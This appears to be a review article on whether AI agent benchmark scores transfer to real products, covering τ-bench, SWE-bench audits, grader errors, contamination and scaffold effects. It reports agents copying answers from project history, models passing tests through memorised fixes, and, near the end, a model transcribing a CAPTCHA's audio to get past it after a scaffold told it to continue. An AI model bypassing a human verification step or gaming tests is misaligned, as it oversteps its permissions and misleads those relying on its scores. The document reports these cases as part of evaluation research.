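- Identifying the product's own risks. A tool that writes up doctors' visits can transcribe fluently and still drop a "not" from the patient's record. A general list of language-model risks may not include that.
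- Building a realistic test. A simulated payment tool may leave out the access controls that matter most in the real one, and privacy rules may stop a company from reading the conversations it wants to imitate.
- Interpreting the number. If testers searching for failures succeed in 30 attempts out of 100, it doesn't follow that 30% of customers will meet a failure.
- Verifying the outcome. A security assistant can summarize its scans accurately without having scanned the most important machines.
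- Arguing for transfer. Somebody has to list what differs between the tested system and the product, and explain why the result survives those differences.
- Judging whether the evidence is enough for the decision. A result that justifies fixing a fault may not justify a launch.

They recommend a written record that ties one version of a product and one limited claim to one decision. It has 13 groups of fields, including the prompts, the permissions and the events that should trigger a new test. A reviewer marks the evidence as supporting the claim, partly supporting it, not supporting it, contradicting it or leaving it undetermined. The record ends with a short statement of what the evidence doesn't establish and what to do about that.

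For the retailer's version 12, such a statement might read: "If our tools resemble the benchmark's, the τ-bench score partly supports the claim that the assistant can find orders and change them correctly. It does not establish that the assistant applies our rule on sale items or resists fraud. The assistant must do both before we let it refund $100 without staff, so we will test both first."

This position paper draws on the three practitioners' experience and earlier literature, and its twelve product examples are illustrations rather than recorded incidents, so it can't be used to estimate how often transfer fails or by how much. Palia and colleagues also acknowledge that companies could fill in the record as "compliance theater", and that nobody has yet shown that using it changes decisions.

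### From τ-bench's shop to a real one

τ-bench's retail tasks are about as close to the refund assistant as a public benchmark gets, which makes them a fair test of transfer.

| | τ-bench retail | Refund assistant | Effect on the inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | A language model with a script that allows one correct outcome | Real customers, some of them confused or dishonest | Breaks it for success rates and fraud |
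| Policy | Simplified rules, close to common sense | The retailer's own rules and exceptions | Breaks it for rule-following |
| Tools | 15 functions for an invented shop | Similar functions for real orders and payments | The retailer can probably argue it away after a short check |
| Permissions | Cancel, change, return and exchange orders; change addresses | Refund up to $100, pass the rest to staff | Depends on the failure; narrower permissions can limit harm |
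| Stakes | None | Money and customers' trust | Changes how good a score has to be |
| Grader | Final database and a few required facts | Also identity, policy, confirmation and tone | Breaks it for everything the grader ignores |

The argument is easiest to make for tool use. Yao and colleagues examined 36 retail tasks that GPT-4o failed because of its own errors. In 55% of them, it gave the customer wrong information or called the right tool with the wrong details, for example by picking the wrong lamp from a long inventory. A model that picks the wrong items from one shop's inventory will probably do the same with another's. A retailer can check this in an afternoon by giving the model the shop's tool descriptions and some orders to look up.

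Another 25% of the failures were wrong decisions, which depend much more on the policy. In one, a customer wanted to exchange two items. τ-bench's shop allows only one exchange per order, so the agent should have collected both items before acting, but it exchanged the first and then could not exchange the second. A retailer without that rule would never see this failure, so the benchmark can underestimate an agent as well as overestimate it.

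The remaining 19% were requests with several parts, and the agent completed only some of the parts. Whether this matters to the retailer depends on how often its customers ask for several things at once, which it can check in its old emails.

The difference in graders is harder to dismiss, because an agent can pass a retail task without asking the customer to confirm. If the grader never checks for confirmation, a higher score is not evidence that the agent asks for it. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) also found that a widely used evaluator can miss a serious type of failure on τ²-bench.

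The stakes affect what success rate the retailer can accept, even if they don't change how often the assistant is right. An 85% success rate might be fine for an assistant that drafts replies for staff to check, but far too low for one that pays out money by itself.

The model's version and scaffold may differ too. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends treating a single study's findings as information about one specific configuration. The retailer can sensibly start by treating a benchmark score the same way, then apply it more broadly using arguments like the one about tools.

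### When the product is safer than its model

A product can also be less risky than the score suggests. Suppose that in a public security test, a model tries to send a refund to a stranger's card in 5 out of 100 trials. It may try just as often in the retailer's product, but the payment tool there accepts only the card that paid for the order, so no money reaches the wrong card.

Palia and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the model's tendency separately from how well the product's controls work. A company that rejected this model for its 5% failure rate might give up an otherwise better assistant over a problem that the company's payment system already solves.

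However, the control stops only what it checks for, so it won't prevent a refund to the right card for a kettle the customer broke on purpose. The retailer also has to test the control, since one forgotten route to the payment system would bring the 5% back.

Kapoor and colleagues point out that agent benchmarks usually give the agent no human help, although users often correct an assistant or approve its actions. They cite a study in which simple feedback raised GPT-4's score on hard programming problems from 0% to over 86%. A score obtained without such help could greatly understate how well a product performs when staff work alongside the agent.

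### How a different mix of cases reverses a ranking

A buyer may care less about the exact score than about which agent is better. Rankings can fail to transfer too, even if every individual result does. Suppose two agents have these success rates:

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Benchmark: 80% easy, 20% hard | Product: 40% easy, 60% hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 90% | 50% | 82% | 66% |
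| Agent B | 80% | 70% | 78% | 74% |

Agent A scores 90 on easy tasks and 50 on hard ones. The benchmark is 80% easy tasks, so A's overall score is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82, four points above Agent B's. With both agents unchanged, B leads by eight points in the product, where most cases are hard. B overtakes A when the share of easy tasks falls below two thirds.

*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) proves a general version of this. It uses the Wasserstein distance to measure how far a benchmark's mix of difficulty is from the intended one. This is the share of tasks that would have to move along a difficulty scale, multiplied by how far they would move. The distance limits how much the gap between two models can change. In the example, if easy tasks are at 0 on the scale and hard ones at 1, 40 per cent of the tasks have to move the whole way, so the distance is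 0.4. A leads B by 10 points on easy tasks and trails by 20 on hard ones, a difference of 30 points. Multiplying 30 by 0.4 gives 12, which is the swing from A leading by four to B leading by eight.

Such reversals also occur in real data. *Right Family, Wrong Skill* (2026) compares methods of finding the right "skill", a reusable set of instructions, for an agent. Most of its test queries belong to two types. Each method's answers stayed the same, but RRF came first when the larger type had no weight, and BGE reranking came first when that type had at least half the weight.

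Rankings don't always change, though. If one agent is better than another at every type of task, it ranks higher under any mix. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a benchmark of investment-banking work, tried several ways of weighting grading criteria such as following instructions and managing risk, and no model moved by more than one place. The mix of tasks stayed the same, so this doesn't settle whether a bank with different work would get the same ranking.

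If a benchmark publishes results by task type, a buyer can reweight them to match its own mix of tasks, as in the last column of the table. This assumes that each agent succeeds as often on the buyer's hard cases as on the benchmark's, and that the types are narrow enough for the cases in each to be similar. If "hard" means long conversations in the benchmark and angry customers in the shop, the 70% doesn't apply to the shop. The buyer also has to know that mix, which a company without users can only guess.

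Reweighting cannot make up for a type of task that the benchmark leaves out. Suppose 30% of the retailer's cases are easy, 50% are hard, and 20% involve a photo of the damage, which the benchmark doesn't test. The easy and hard cases contribute 52 points to agent A's score and 59 to B's. The photo cases could add anything from 0 to 20 points to either, so A would score between 52% and 72% and B between 59% and 79%. A would score higher overall if its success rate on photo cases were more than 35 percentage points above B's, but the retailer can't find out whether it is by reweighting the other tasks.

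Weights that suit ranking models can also be wrong for judging one product. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) assigns public benchmarks to types of financial work and gives more weight to those that separate the best models. If all the models do well on the task that takes up most of a bank's day, that task gets little weight, and the final score depends mostly on work the bank rarely does.

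### When the benchmark serves a different buyer

Kapoor and colleagues use a benchmark called NovelQA to show what goes wrong when a buyer relies on model evaluation rather than downstream evaluation. NovelQA tests whether models can answer questions about whole novels, some over a million words long. The model receives each novel once, together with all the questions about it, which number between 5 and 100.

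NovelQA tests models efficiently by asking its questions about a novel together, but readers usually ask one at a time. A system that gives the model the entire novel then has to process it again for every question. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) instead finds the relevant passages and gives the model only those. Kapoor and colleagues found the two approaches about equally accurate. RAG cost half as much under NovelQA's procedure, but less than a twentieth as much when questions were asked separately. A company building a book assistant from the benchmark's cost figures would have underestimated RAG's cost advantage tenfold.

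They don't blame NovelQA's developers, who never said the benchmark was suitable for this purpose. The accuracy was fine, but the benchmark's procedure didn't match how people would use the product, so measuring accuracy better doesn't solve the problem.

Kapoor and colleagues' other concern is that developers can fit an agent to the benchmark. Most agent benchmarks have only a few hundred tasks, so in principle an agent could score 100% on many of them by looking up stored answers. The usual protection is a hold-out set, meaning tasks that the agent's developers can't see. Which tasks to hold out depends on how general the agent should be:

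| Intended ability | What to hold out | Benchmarks with a suitable hold-out |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of task under fixed conditions | More examples of the same kind | 1 of 2 |
| One kind of task under changing conditions, such as booking flights after the website's layout changes | Examples from changed conditions | 4 of 10 |
| Any task in one domain, such as web browsing | Whole tasks | 3 of 18 |
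| Tasks in any domain | Whole domains | 0 of 3 |

Kapoor and colleagues found that only 8 of the 33 benchmarks had a suitable hold-out, even though they gave credit for planned ones. Seventeen had no hold-out and no announced plans for one. The researchers sometimes had to guess how general a benchmark was meant to be, so the count for each row is approximate. Some later benchmarks do better, including SWE-Bench Pro, which has 858 held-out tasks.

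WebArena shows what can happen without one. STeP once led the leaderboard with a score of 35.8%, over ten points ahead of the next agent. Its developers had written fixed procedures for particular WebArena tasks. For example, to open a forum member's profile, the agent added "/user/" and the member's name to the site's address. This worked every time in WebArena but would fail if the forum changed its addresses.

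Kapoor and colleagues consider that design reasonable for STeP's purpose, which was to handle tasks known in advance. A company with a few fixed tasks on a stable website might want an agent like that. But a company that needed an agent for unfamiliar websites would have learned very little from STeP's first-place ranking.

### Agent benchmarks and public-sector requirements

These cases show that a benchmark can mislead a particular buyer, but not how common the mismatch is. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, examined it for one group of buyers, government bodies. From public administration research they derived what such a body would need from a benchmark:

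- tasks that are useful in themselves and depend on one another, as steps in an office procedure do
- realistic tasks and data
- work that is specific to the public sector or under the same legal demands
- a measure of cost
- a measure of fairness, such as a comparison of results across languages.

They then searched a preprint server and three major conference collections for papers on benchmarks for language-model agents and found just over 1,300. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, screened the papers and checked them against the criteria. Before the final analysis, the researchers refined their definitions over three rounds, using 54 papers that two of them had each labelled.

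No benchmark met all the criteria. Of those that passed the screening, 20.7% reported cost, 1.9% reported fairness, and 77.6% reported neither; one reported both. Only eight combined a connected process with public-sector work, in areas such as court administration and climate finance.

The model's labels agreed poorly with the researchers' on whether a benchmark tested a connected process. The model applied this label 27.3% of the time, and the researchers 8.8%. Rystrøm and colleagues argue that a lenient model makes their main finding safer, because it would be more likely to label an incomplete benchmark as complete than to miss a complete one. But the model was stricter than the researchers on public-sector relevance (15.2% against 23.5%), so it could have missed some relevant benchmarks. It is unlikely to have missed many complete ones, because the figures for cost and fairness were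 very low.

The criteria are also demanding by design, and Rystrøm and colleagues didn't consider whether it was feasible to build a benchmark that met them all. They didn't test whether benchmarks that meet more criteria predict better results in government offices, either. The review doesn't establish that the agents would fail, but it does establish that the information is missing, which is reason enough for an official not to approve an agent on these scores alone.

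### Do the weaknesses multiply?

A benchmark can have several moderate weaknesses at once, and Caban proposes a model of how they combine. It gives three stages of an agent benchmark a validity between 0 and 1. *V*₁ is how well the tasks represent the intended ability, *V*₂ is how closely results with simulated users match results with real ones, and *V*₃ is how well the grader agrees with an independent standard. The validity of the whole is then at most their product:

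V(total) ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃

If the tasks lose 30% of the valid signal, the simulation loses 20% of the remainder, and the grading loses 25% of what is then left, 42% of the signal remains (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75), even though each loss looks tolerable on its own.

Caban calls this a conceptual bound, not a proved theorem. It assumes that the three losses are independent, and its inputs are rough. For τ-bench's retail tasks he uses a *V*₁ of 0.62, but that figure comes from the airline tasks, where an agent that did nothing passed 38%. His *V*₂, from a comparison of simulated and real users, is 0.88 for speakers of Standard American English and 0.80 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. This difference matters to a retailer that serves both groups, even if multiplying the factors is wrong.

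He gives no *V*₃ for any of the benchmarks he examines, so he gives no total either. SWE-bench and τ-bench grade with a fixed rule, which always gives the same output the same grade, so a measure of agreement between graders makes no sense for them. A fixed rule can still be wrong every time. For example, a rule that checks for the word "Paris" in an answer about the capital of France will accept "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is".

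Even a buyer who had all three numbers couldn't correct a score by multiplying them together. A result of 0.42 doesn't mean that an agent with 82% on the benchmark really has 34%. Some weaknesses also matter less when comparing agents. If a simulated customer's mistakes lower every agent's score by five points, the scores are too low but the ranking is still right. Multiplying the numbers is most useful as a reminder that careful grading can't make up for unrepresentative tasks.

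### What a public score is good for

General scores still have value, as most of their critics acknowledge. Caban thinks agent evaluations give a "directional signal". Rystrøm and colleagues accept that general benchmarks can measure abilities that government offices need, such as producing text in a required format. Kapoor and colleagues attribute much of the progress in machine learning over the last half century to benchmarks that compare competitors on equal terms.

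Public scores are also cheap. In 2024, running GPT-4o on a τ-bench retail task cost about 38 cents for the agent and 23 cents for the simulated customer, and a buyer can read the published results for free. Writing and labelling a few hundred private cases takes staff weeks, and the retailer can't do that for every model on sale. A leaderboard may compare dozens of models under the same conditions, including models the retailer never runs in its private tests.

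General benchmarks are especially good at revealing that a model lacks basic abilities. GPT-3.5 passed only 20% of τ-bench's retail tasks, and on average it made about two tool calls per task with a customer, product or order number that didn't exist. GPT-4o made fewer than one such call every two tasks. A model that invents order numbers in a simplified shop is a poor candidate for a real one, regardless of the real shop's refund policy. The retailer can reject it without a detailed argument that the benchmark result applies to its own shop, though a quick trial in its own scaffold would rule out a badly matched prompt or tool format as the cause.

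A high score is weaker evidence, because an agent can have every general skill that the benchmark requires and still fail on the retailer's own rules. The retailer should therefore use public scores to make a shortlist, and include more than the top scorer. In the example with two agents, shortlisting only the top scorer would have left the retailer with A, the worse choice for the product. If the retailer had also shortlisted B, which scored four points lower, tests on its own cases could have shown that B was better.

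## Audits of the benchmarks themselves

A benchmark's scores can be wrong even when its tasks exactly match a buyer's work, because graders sometimes fail good results and pass bad ones. Auditors look for these mistakes by comparing a task's description with its tests, or by reading what an agent did and grading it again.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets two requirements for agent benchmarks. Outcome validity means that an agent passes if and only if it has completed the task. Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to test. Zhu, Jin and colleagues turned these requirements into a checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, WebArena, τ-bench and GAIA. Seven fell short on outcome validity and seven on task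 validity. The developers of eight had not acknowledged weaknesses in their benchmarks' design.

### Tests that reject good fixes

OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified covered the 138 tasks, out of 500, that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults in their tests or descriptions.

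The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the fix. For example, one task is to make the diagrams produced by Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, show the types that programmers have declared. The developers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name. The task description doesn't include the name, so an agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails.

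Another 18.8% of the tasks had tests for features the description left out. For example, one fix in the mathematics library SymPy resolved three issues. The task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

These percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model found hard, and a faulty test makes a task hard. But 59.4% of the 138 audited tasks is 82, so if the engineers' judgements are right, at least 16.4% of all 500 tasks are faulty. The engineers didn't examine the other 362 tasks, and they were unlikely to find tests that are too lenient, since o3 would usually have passed those.

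Brand and Denain had earlier estimated that only 5–10% of the benchmark was flawed. They checked 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading agents had solved, and judged 14 invalid. Applying that rate to all the unsolved tasks gives about 6% of the benchmark, and extending it to tasks that only one or two agents had solved gives about 10%. The two audits used different samples and probably different standards too, since Brand and Denain rejected 35% of their hard tasks and OpenAI rejected 59%. Reviewers can reasonably disagree about how much an agent should infer from a project's conventions. OpenAI had many more reviewers, though it also sells models that the benchmark ranks.

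An automated audit supports OpenAI on its two published examples, the Pylint and SymPy tasks. For *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had an agent built on Claude inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent flagged both examples without reading OpenAI's post. It reported major faults in 25.7% of all tasks, with rates ranging from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety.

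Some of those findings are false alarms. Human reviewers fully confirmed 73% of a sample of 56 major findings, and at least partly confirmed 91%. When Wang and colleagues removed flagged tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the average score rose by 9.9% and some models changed rank. The increase is consistent with faults that cause correct solutions to fail, although removing any group of hard tasks would also raise scores.

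### How a model scores 80% when 30% of the tasks are broken

After its first audit, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. It withdrew the recommendation in July 2026, after auditing Pro's 731 public tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of them for two reviews. In one, AI agents ran the tests and studied failed attempts before a researcher made the final decision. This review classified 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five software engineers assessed each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter hadn't flagged.

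Many of the faults resembled those in SWE-bench Verified. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes one case in which the instructions called for a single space but the hidden test required two, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail. The audit also found misleading descriptions and tests so lenient that an incomplete fix could pass.

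Even so, the best model passed 80.3% of the tasks, up from 23.3% eight months earlier. That is 587 passes and 144 failures. If every broken task had been impossible, nobody could have scored that high:

| | Agent-assisted review | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Highest possible score if all were impossible | 72.6% | 65.9% |
| Broken tasks the best model must have passed | At least 56 | At least 105 |
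| Broken tasks whose main fault was lenient tests | 30 | 69 |

The third row assumes that all 144 of the model's failures were on broken tasks. If some were on sound tasks, the model passed more of the broken ones.

Lenient tests explain part of this, since a model can pass them with a partial solution. But even if the model passed every task in the last row, it must also have passed at least 26 tasks with other faults by the first count, or 36 by the second. It may have inferred unstated requirements from the surrounding code, or reproduced the original fixes from its training data. Agents can also take shortcuts, such as copying the answer from a project's history.

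The 80.3% therefore reflects both undeserved passes and undeserved failures, so a buyer can't correct it by adding or subtracting 30 points.

SWE-bench Verified presents the same puzzle. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a leaderboard the company has since archived, lists Claude Opus 5 at 97% on 1 September. The model therefore failed only 15 of the 500 tasks and passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI considered flawed. Either it knew or guessed what the tests required, or OpenAI's reviewers judged some of those tasks too harshly.

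### Answers in the training data

OpenAI also looked for contamination by having GPT-5 question three other models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, about the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 had the official fix and 15 turns to draw out details. A judge model rated how much task-specific information each reply contained. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed the answer.

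All three models could reproduce the fix or exact wording from the description for some tasks. On the Django login task, GPT-5.2 produced the same early exit that Django's developers had added, using only part of one sentence of the issue. Gemini 3 Flash recited another task's description and fix from its identifier alone.

OpenAI didn't publish the share of tasks affected, and a model that can reproduce a fix when prompted may not have used it in the test. But there is more direct evidence from 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 solved even though OpenAI considered them almost impossible. On one Django task, the tests required a parameter, `edit_only`, that wasn't in the task description, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of Django had introduced it.

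*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which models had to name the faulty file from the text of an issue alone. They were right 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified and 53% on projects they hadn't seen, though those projects may also have been harder. In their own test, Liu and colleagues found no evidence that leading agents do better on older issues, which have had more time to get into training data. However, an issue's age is only a rough guide to whether a model has seen it.

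In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained small, old models on the public test questions of HELM Lite to see how far contamination could raise their scores. A model with 69 million parameters, trained on nine of the ten scenarios, beat the leaderboard's best result on all nine. It scored 88.5% on MMLU, against 80.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the tenth scenario, the science quiz OpenBookQA, it scored zero, while the best model on the leaderboard scored 97.2%. Guessing among four choices would have given about 25%, so the model probably wasn't answering in the right format.

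This model would be useless in any product, and a buyer would notice within minutes. The experiment shows that memory alone can produce a top HELM score, but not that any company's model got its score that way. Partial exposure to the test questions is harder to detect in a capable model, because the model also does well on questions it hasn't seen.

Errors in a benchmark's answer key can sometimes help reveal memorisation. Wang and colleagues cite a recheck of MMLU that found errors in 6.49% of the questions. A model that matched the key's wrong answers would look more suspicious than one that lost points on those questions.

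### τ-bench, WebArena and GAIA

In some τ-bench tasks, the simulated customer asks for something the policy forbids, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The database should then stay unchanged, so an agent that does nothing passes. Zhu and colleagues found that 38% of the original airline tasks are of this kind, which is how an agent that does nothing outscored one based on GPT-4o. Another 2% of airline tasks check only for text copied from the database, and an agent could pass those by pasting the entire database into a message.

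The retailer has less reason to worry about the shop tasks, of which 6% reward an agent for doing nothing and 3.6% for pasting everything. Sierra has since corrected the older tasks in τ³-bench, but some researchers have made their own selections from the original. *ReIn* (2026), a study of how agents recover from mistakes in conversation, reports unreliable answer keys and keeps only 27 of the 50 airline tasks and 71 of the 115 retail tasks. It excludes some of the others because they didn't suit the experiment, so the number removed isn't a count of errors.

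Zhu and colleagues found that lenient grading inflated WebArena scores by 1.4–5.2%. Two causes were a loose word search and a judge model that marked empty replies correct when the answer was "N/A".

WebArena's graders also fail agents that completed the task. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks of web and desktop work. Two language models judged every run, and two groups of people independently reviewed 104 of them, including every run on which the models disagreed. Overall, 15.3% of the failures were wrong because the agent had succeeded or the task was broken. In WebArena the figure was 5 out of 23. In one of those runs, the grader rejected an agent's correct list of the five single-book recommendations among a forum's top ten posts about books.

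The sample included only 23 WebArena runs, so the true rate could be from about 10% to 42%. Dong, Ma and colleagues examined only recorded failures, so combining their audit with Zhu and colleagues' figures can't show whether WebArena's scores are too high or too low overall. WebArena Verified's corrections address both errors that raise scores and errors that lower them.

The checklist turned up fewer problems with GAIA's grading. Its questions specify the form of the answer, and most answers are too complex to guess. But Zhu and colleagues found no safeguards against contamination. GAIA has 166 public answers, so an agent searching the web could find the answer to the question it's working on. Dong, Ma and colleagues call this "search-time contamination", and note that it's hard to rule out when the task involves looking things up. Zhu and colleagues list no measured effect for GAIA. They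 also note that GAIA doesn't specify tool versions or supply a standard program for handling errors, so two teams could get different scores from the same agent.

### Flaws that reorder systems

Some flaws lower every score without changing the ranking. OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, includes a task that asks for the battery level on a virtual machine with no battery data. Every agent that relies on the machine for its answer fails this task.

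Other flaws favour particular systems. A model that remembers the name `get_annotation` gains on the Pylint task, and an agent that gives up easily gains on τ-bench's impossible requests. Even a grader that is too strict with everyone can distort a comparison if it is stricter with some than with others. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* provides an example with one model, GPT-5.5, in four setups. In all of them the agent kept notes on its progress. Some setups added a written guide, and the limit was either 15 or 25 steps. People reviewed the runs that the original grader had failed and counted those that had in fact completed the task:

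| Setup | Passes out of 165, original grader | Passes after human review |
|---|---|---|
| Notes, 15 steps | 49 | 58 |
| Notes and guide, 15 steps | 49 | 61 |
| Notes, 25 steps | 43 | 57 |
| Notes and guide, 25 steps | 51 | 63 |

The grader missed between 9 and 14 successes per setup, or 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points. According to its scores, the agent with notes alone completed six fewer tasks when given ten extra steps. After review, the difference is one task. A developer who trusted the original scores might have cut the step limit for no good reason. The reviewers didn't recheck the passes, so both the original and the reviewed scores may include undeserved passes.

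Replacing a faulty benchmark can also change a ranking. In June, Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its index of coding agents because some models had copied solutions. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 then rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. The two benchmarks differ in their tasks as well as their faults, so the faults in SWE-bench Pro may explain only part of the change.

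### When the leaders are too close to rank

On 1 September 2026, the ten best agents on SWE-bench Verified's official leaderboard, which includes few of the newest models, had solved between 76% and 80% of the tasks. Adjacent agents in the top 30 were typically 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points apart. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) compares these gaps with the errors in the tests. It uses stricter tests from other researchers, which rejected 17.7% of the median agent's fixes that had passed the original tests. At that rate, a score of 78% would fall to about 64%.

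Better tests rejected between 10.8% and 23.2% of each agent's passes. After allowing for chance, Dong, Zhan and Hu estimate that the rejection rate varies between agents by about two points, still several times the usual gap between neighbours in the ranking. Regrading reversed 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs that hadn't been tied, but about as many pairs changed places when the researchers deleted the same share of each agent's passes at random. The order of neighbours was therefore mostly noise, and the better tests didn't reveal a true order.

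The stricter tests helped separate larger groups of agents. With the original tests, 23 of the top 30 agents were statistically tied with the leader, while with the stricter tests only five agents remained in the leading group. This separation is valid only if the stricter tests are correct, and they may also reject some good fixes. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examines this possibility by asking the projects' maintainers.

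Liu and colleagues found the same crowding without questioning the tests. In their July copy of the leaderboard, the top two agents had each solved 396 tasks. The top ten had all solved the same 285 tasks and failed the same 51, so only the other 164 could separate them.

To compare two agents, Liu and colleagues look only at the tasks that one solved and the other didn't. If the first agent wins *b* of these and the second wins *c*, the difference is statistically significant at the usual 5% level when, approximately,

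|b − c| > 1.96 × √(b + c)

Agents ranked next to each other in the top 30 typically had different results on 61 tasks, with one agent ahead on 31 and the other on 30. For the difference to be statistically significant, one of them would have needed to win 39 to 22. None of the 29 neighbouring pairs differed significantly. On the full SWE-bench test set, which has 2,294 tasks and a much wider range of agents, 14 of 23 pairs did.

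Removing the tasks that all the leading agents pass or all fail makes the gaps between their scores look bigger. When Liu and colleagues kept only the 209 tasks that some of the top 20 agents passed and others failed, the range of scores in the top 30 grew from 8.8 points to 18.7. Agents with neighbouring ranks still didn't differ significantly, because the removed tasks had never helped to tell the agents apart.

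The mix of projects in a benchmark also adds uncertainty to its rankings, as a change of prompt can. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) gives each software project equal weight, although Django supplies nearly half the tasks. Of the 45 pairs among the top ten agents, only five had a stable order, and 39 had too little data to decide.

Saturation can also hide differences that the tests have already measured. Dong, Zhan and Hu reran 13 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. The tests for these tasks compute a quantity such as running time but report only a pass or a fail. Three models tied on pass rate. All of their runs passed a task about speeding up a financial calculation, but Claude Opus 5 typically made the code 10.9 times faster, while the other two made it 1.3 times faster. Among the tied leaders on the full benchmark, the median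 cost of a run ranged from $0.44 to $2.47 for the four agents with comparable prices, so a buyer choosing among them would learn more from the cost than from their ranks.

### Audit trails and private tests

In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Each published score would come with a record of how the benchmark was reviewed, what was removed, which unstated details the tests require and what was done about leaks. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, developers would publish a second score for that part. He criticises OpenAI for publishing the results of its audits without the verdict on each task, which outsiders would need to check the findings or rescore their models. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, released all of their findings.

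An audit trail or a repair can make a score more accurate, but the benchmark still tests the same work. If every error in τ-bench's shop were corrected, the shop would still have its own simple rules and simulated customers.

Ganhotra would apply the same rule to companies' internal benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)" but did not say how it had chosen or checked the tasks.

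The retailer's tests can have the same faults as public ones, and fewer people will look for them. A check that searches for the words "refund issued" will fail an assistant that writes "your money is on its way". Contamination is also possible, although a model is unlikely to have seen the retailer's private cases in training. Dong, Ma and colleagues warn that answers can end up in the documents an agent searches, and that companies may reuse evaluation logs as training data. The retailer's assistant would then do better on the tests than with new customers.

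Private tests also saturate, so Liu and colleagues advise companies to keep adding new tasks from their own work and to track how many tasks still separate the candidates. They also recommend deciding before the test how to count a run that times out, because counting it as a failure instead of leaving it out can change the score considerably.

Checking a small test set can be cheap. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) reports an automated audit of 50 complex bioinformatics tasks that cost less than $15. The retailer could have a model compare each case's instructions with its grader, then ask staff to look at the mismatches. It could also test the grader with two deliberately bad assistants, one that never replies and one that refunds everybody. If 30 of its 100 cases involve customers who aren't entitled to a refund, and the grader looks only at the database, the silent assistant will score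 30% because it leaves the database unchanged.

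## Experiments that change the setup around a fixed model

Even a benchmark with no faulty tasks measures an agent in only one setup, with a particular scaffold, memory limit, scoring rule and task description. The retailer's product will differ in most of these. Several research teams have kept the model or the tasks the same and changed one part of the setup, which is the most direct way to measure how much a score depends on that part.

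### Two models in two scaffolds

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, ran five models in each of four scaffolds on three benchmarks. One benchmark was Terminal-Bench 4, from which they used 63 command-line tasks and counted one run per task. Two of the models and two of the scaffolds gave these results:

| Tasks solved, out of 63 | OpenHands | PI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 36 | 19 |
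| GPT-6 Astra | 31 | 38 |

Claude leads GPT by five tasks in OpenHands, but GPT leads by 19 in PI. Claude solves 17 fewer tasks in PI than in OpenHands, while GPT solves seven more. The effect of the scaffold therefore depends on the model, which statisticians call an interaction. If the change of scaffold had affected both models equally, Claude would still be ahead in PI.

Claude's five-task lead in OpenHands could be due to chance. The 24-task swing between the two scaffolds is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. However, this is one of the most striking contrasts in the study and may overstate the usual effect.

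PI is a minimal scaffold with four tools, and it sets no default time limit on commands. This suits GPT-6 Astra, which sets its own limit on more than half of its commands there, better than it suits Kimi K3. In one image-editing task, Kimi wrote a script that didn't quit the editing program, and in PI the command hung until the task's 40 minutes ran out. Kimi made the same mistake in another scaffold, openJiuwen, but openJiuwen stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported the timeout. Kimi then worked out what was wrong, checked that the image had been saved, and passed.

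A scaffold can also raise a score by pushing the model past a point where many companies would prefer it to stop. On one task, GPT-6 Astra encountered a CAPTCHA in three scaffolds, and each time it stopped and asked the user to solve it. Two of the scaffolds ended the run there, for a score of 0. The third, openJiuwen, automatically told the model to continue, so the model transcribed the CAPTCHA's audio version, passed it and scored 1.

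### How large the effect usually is

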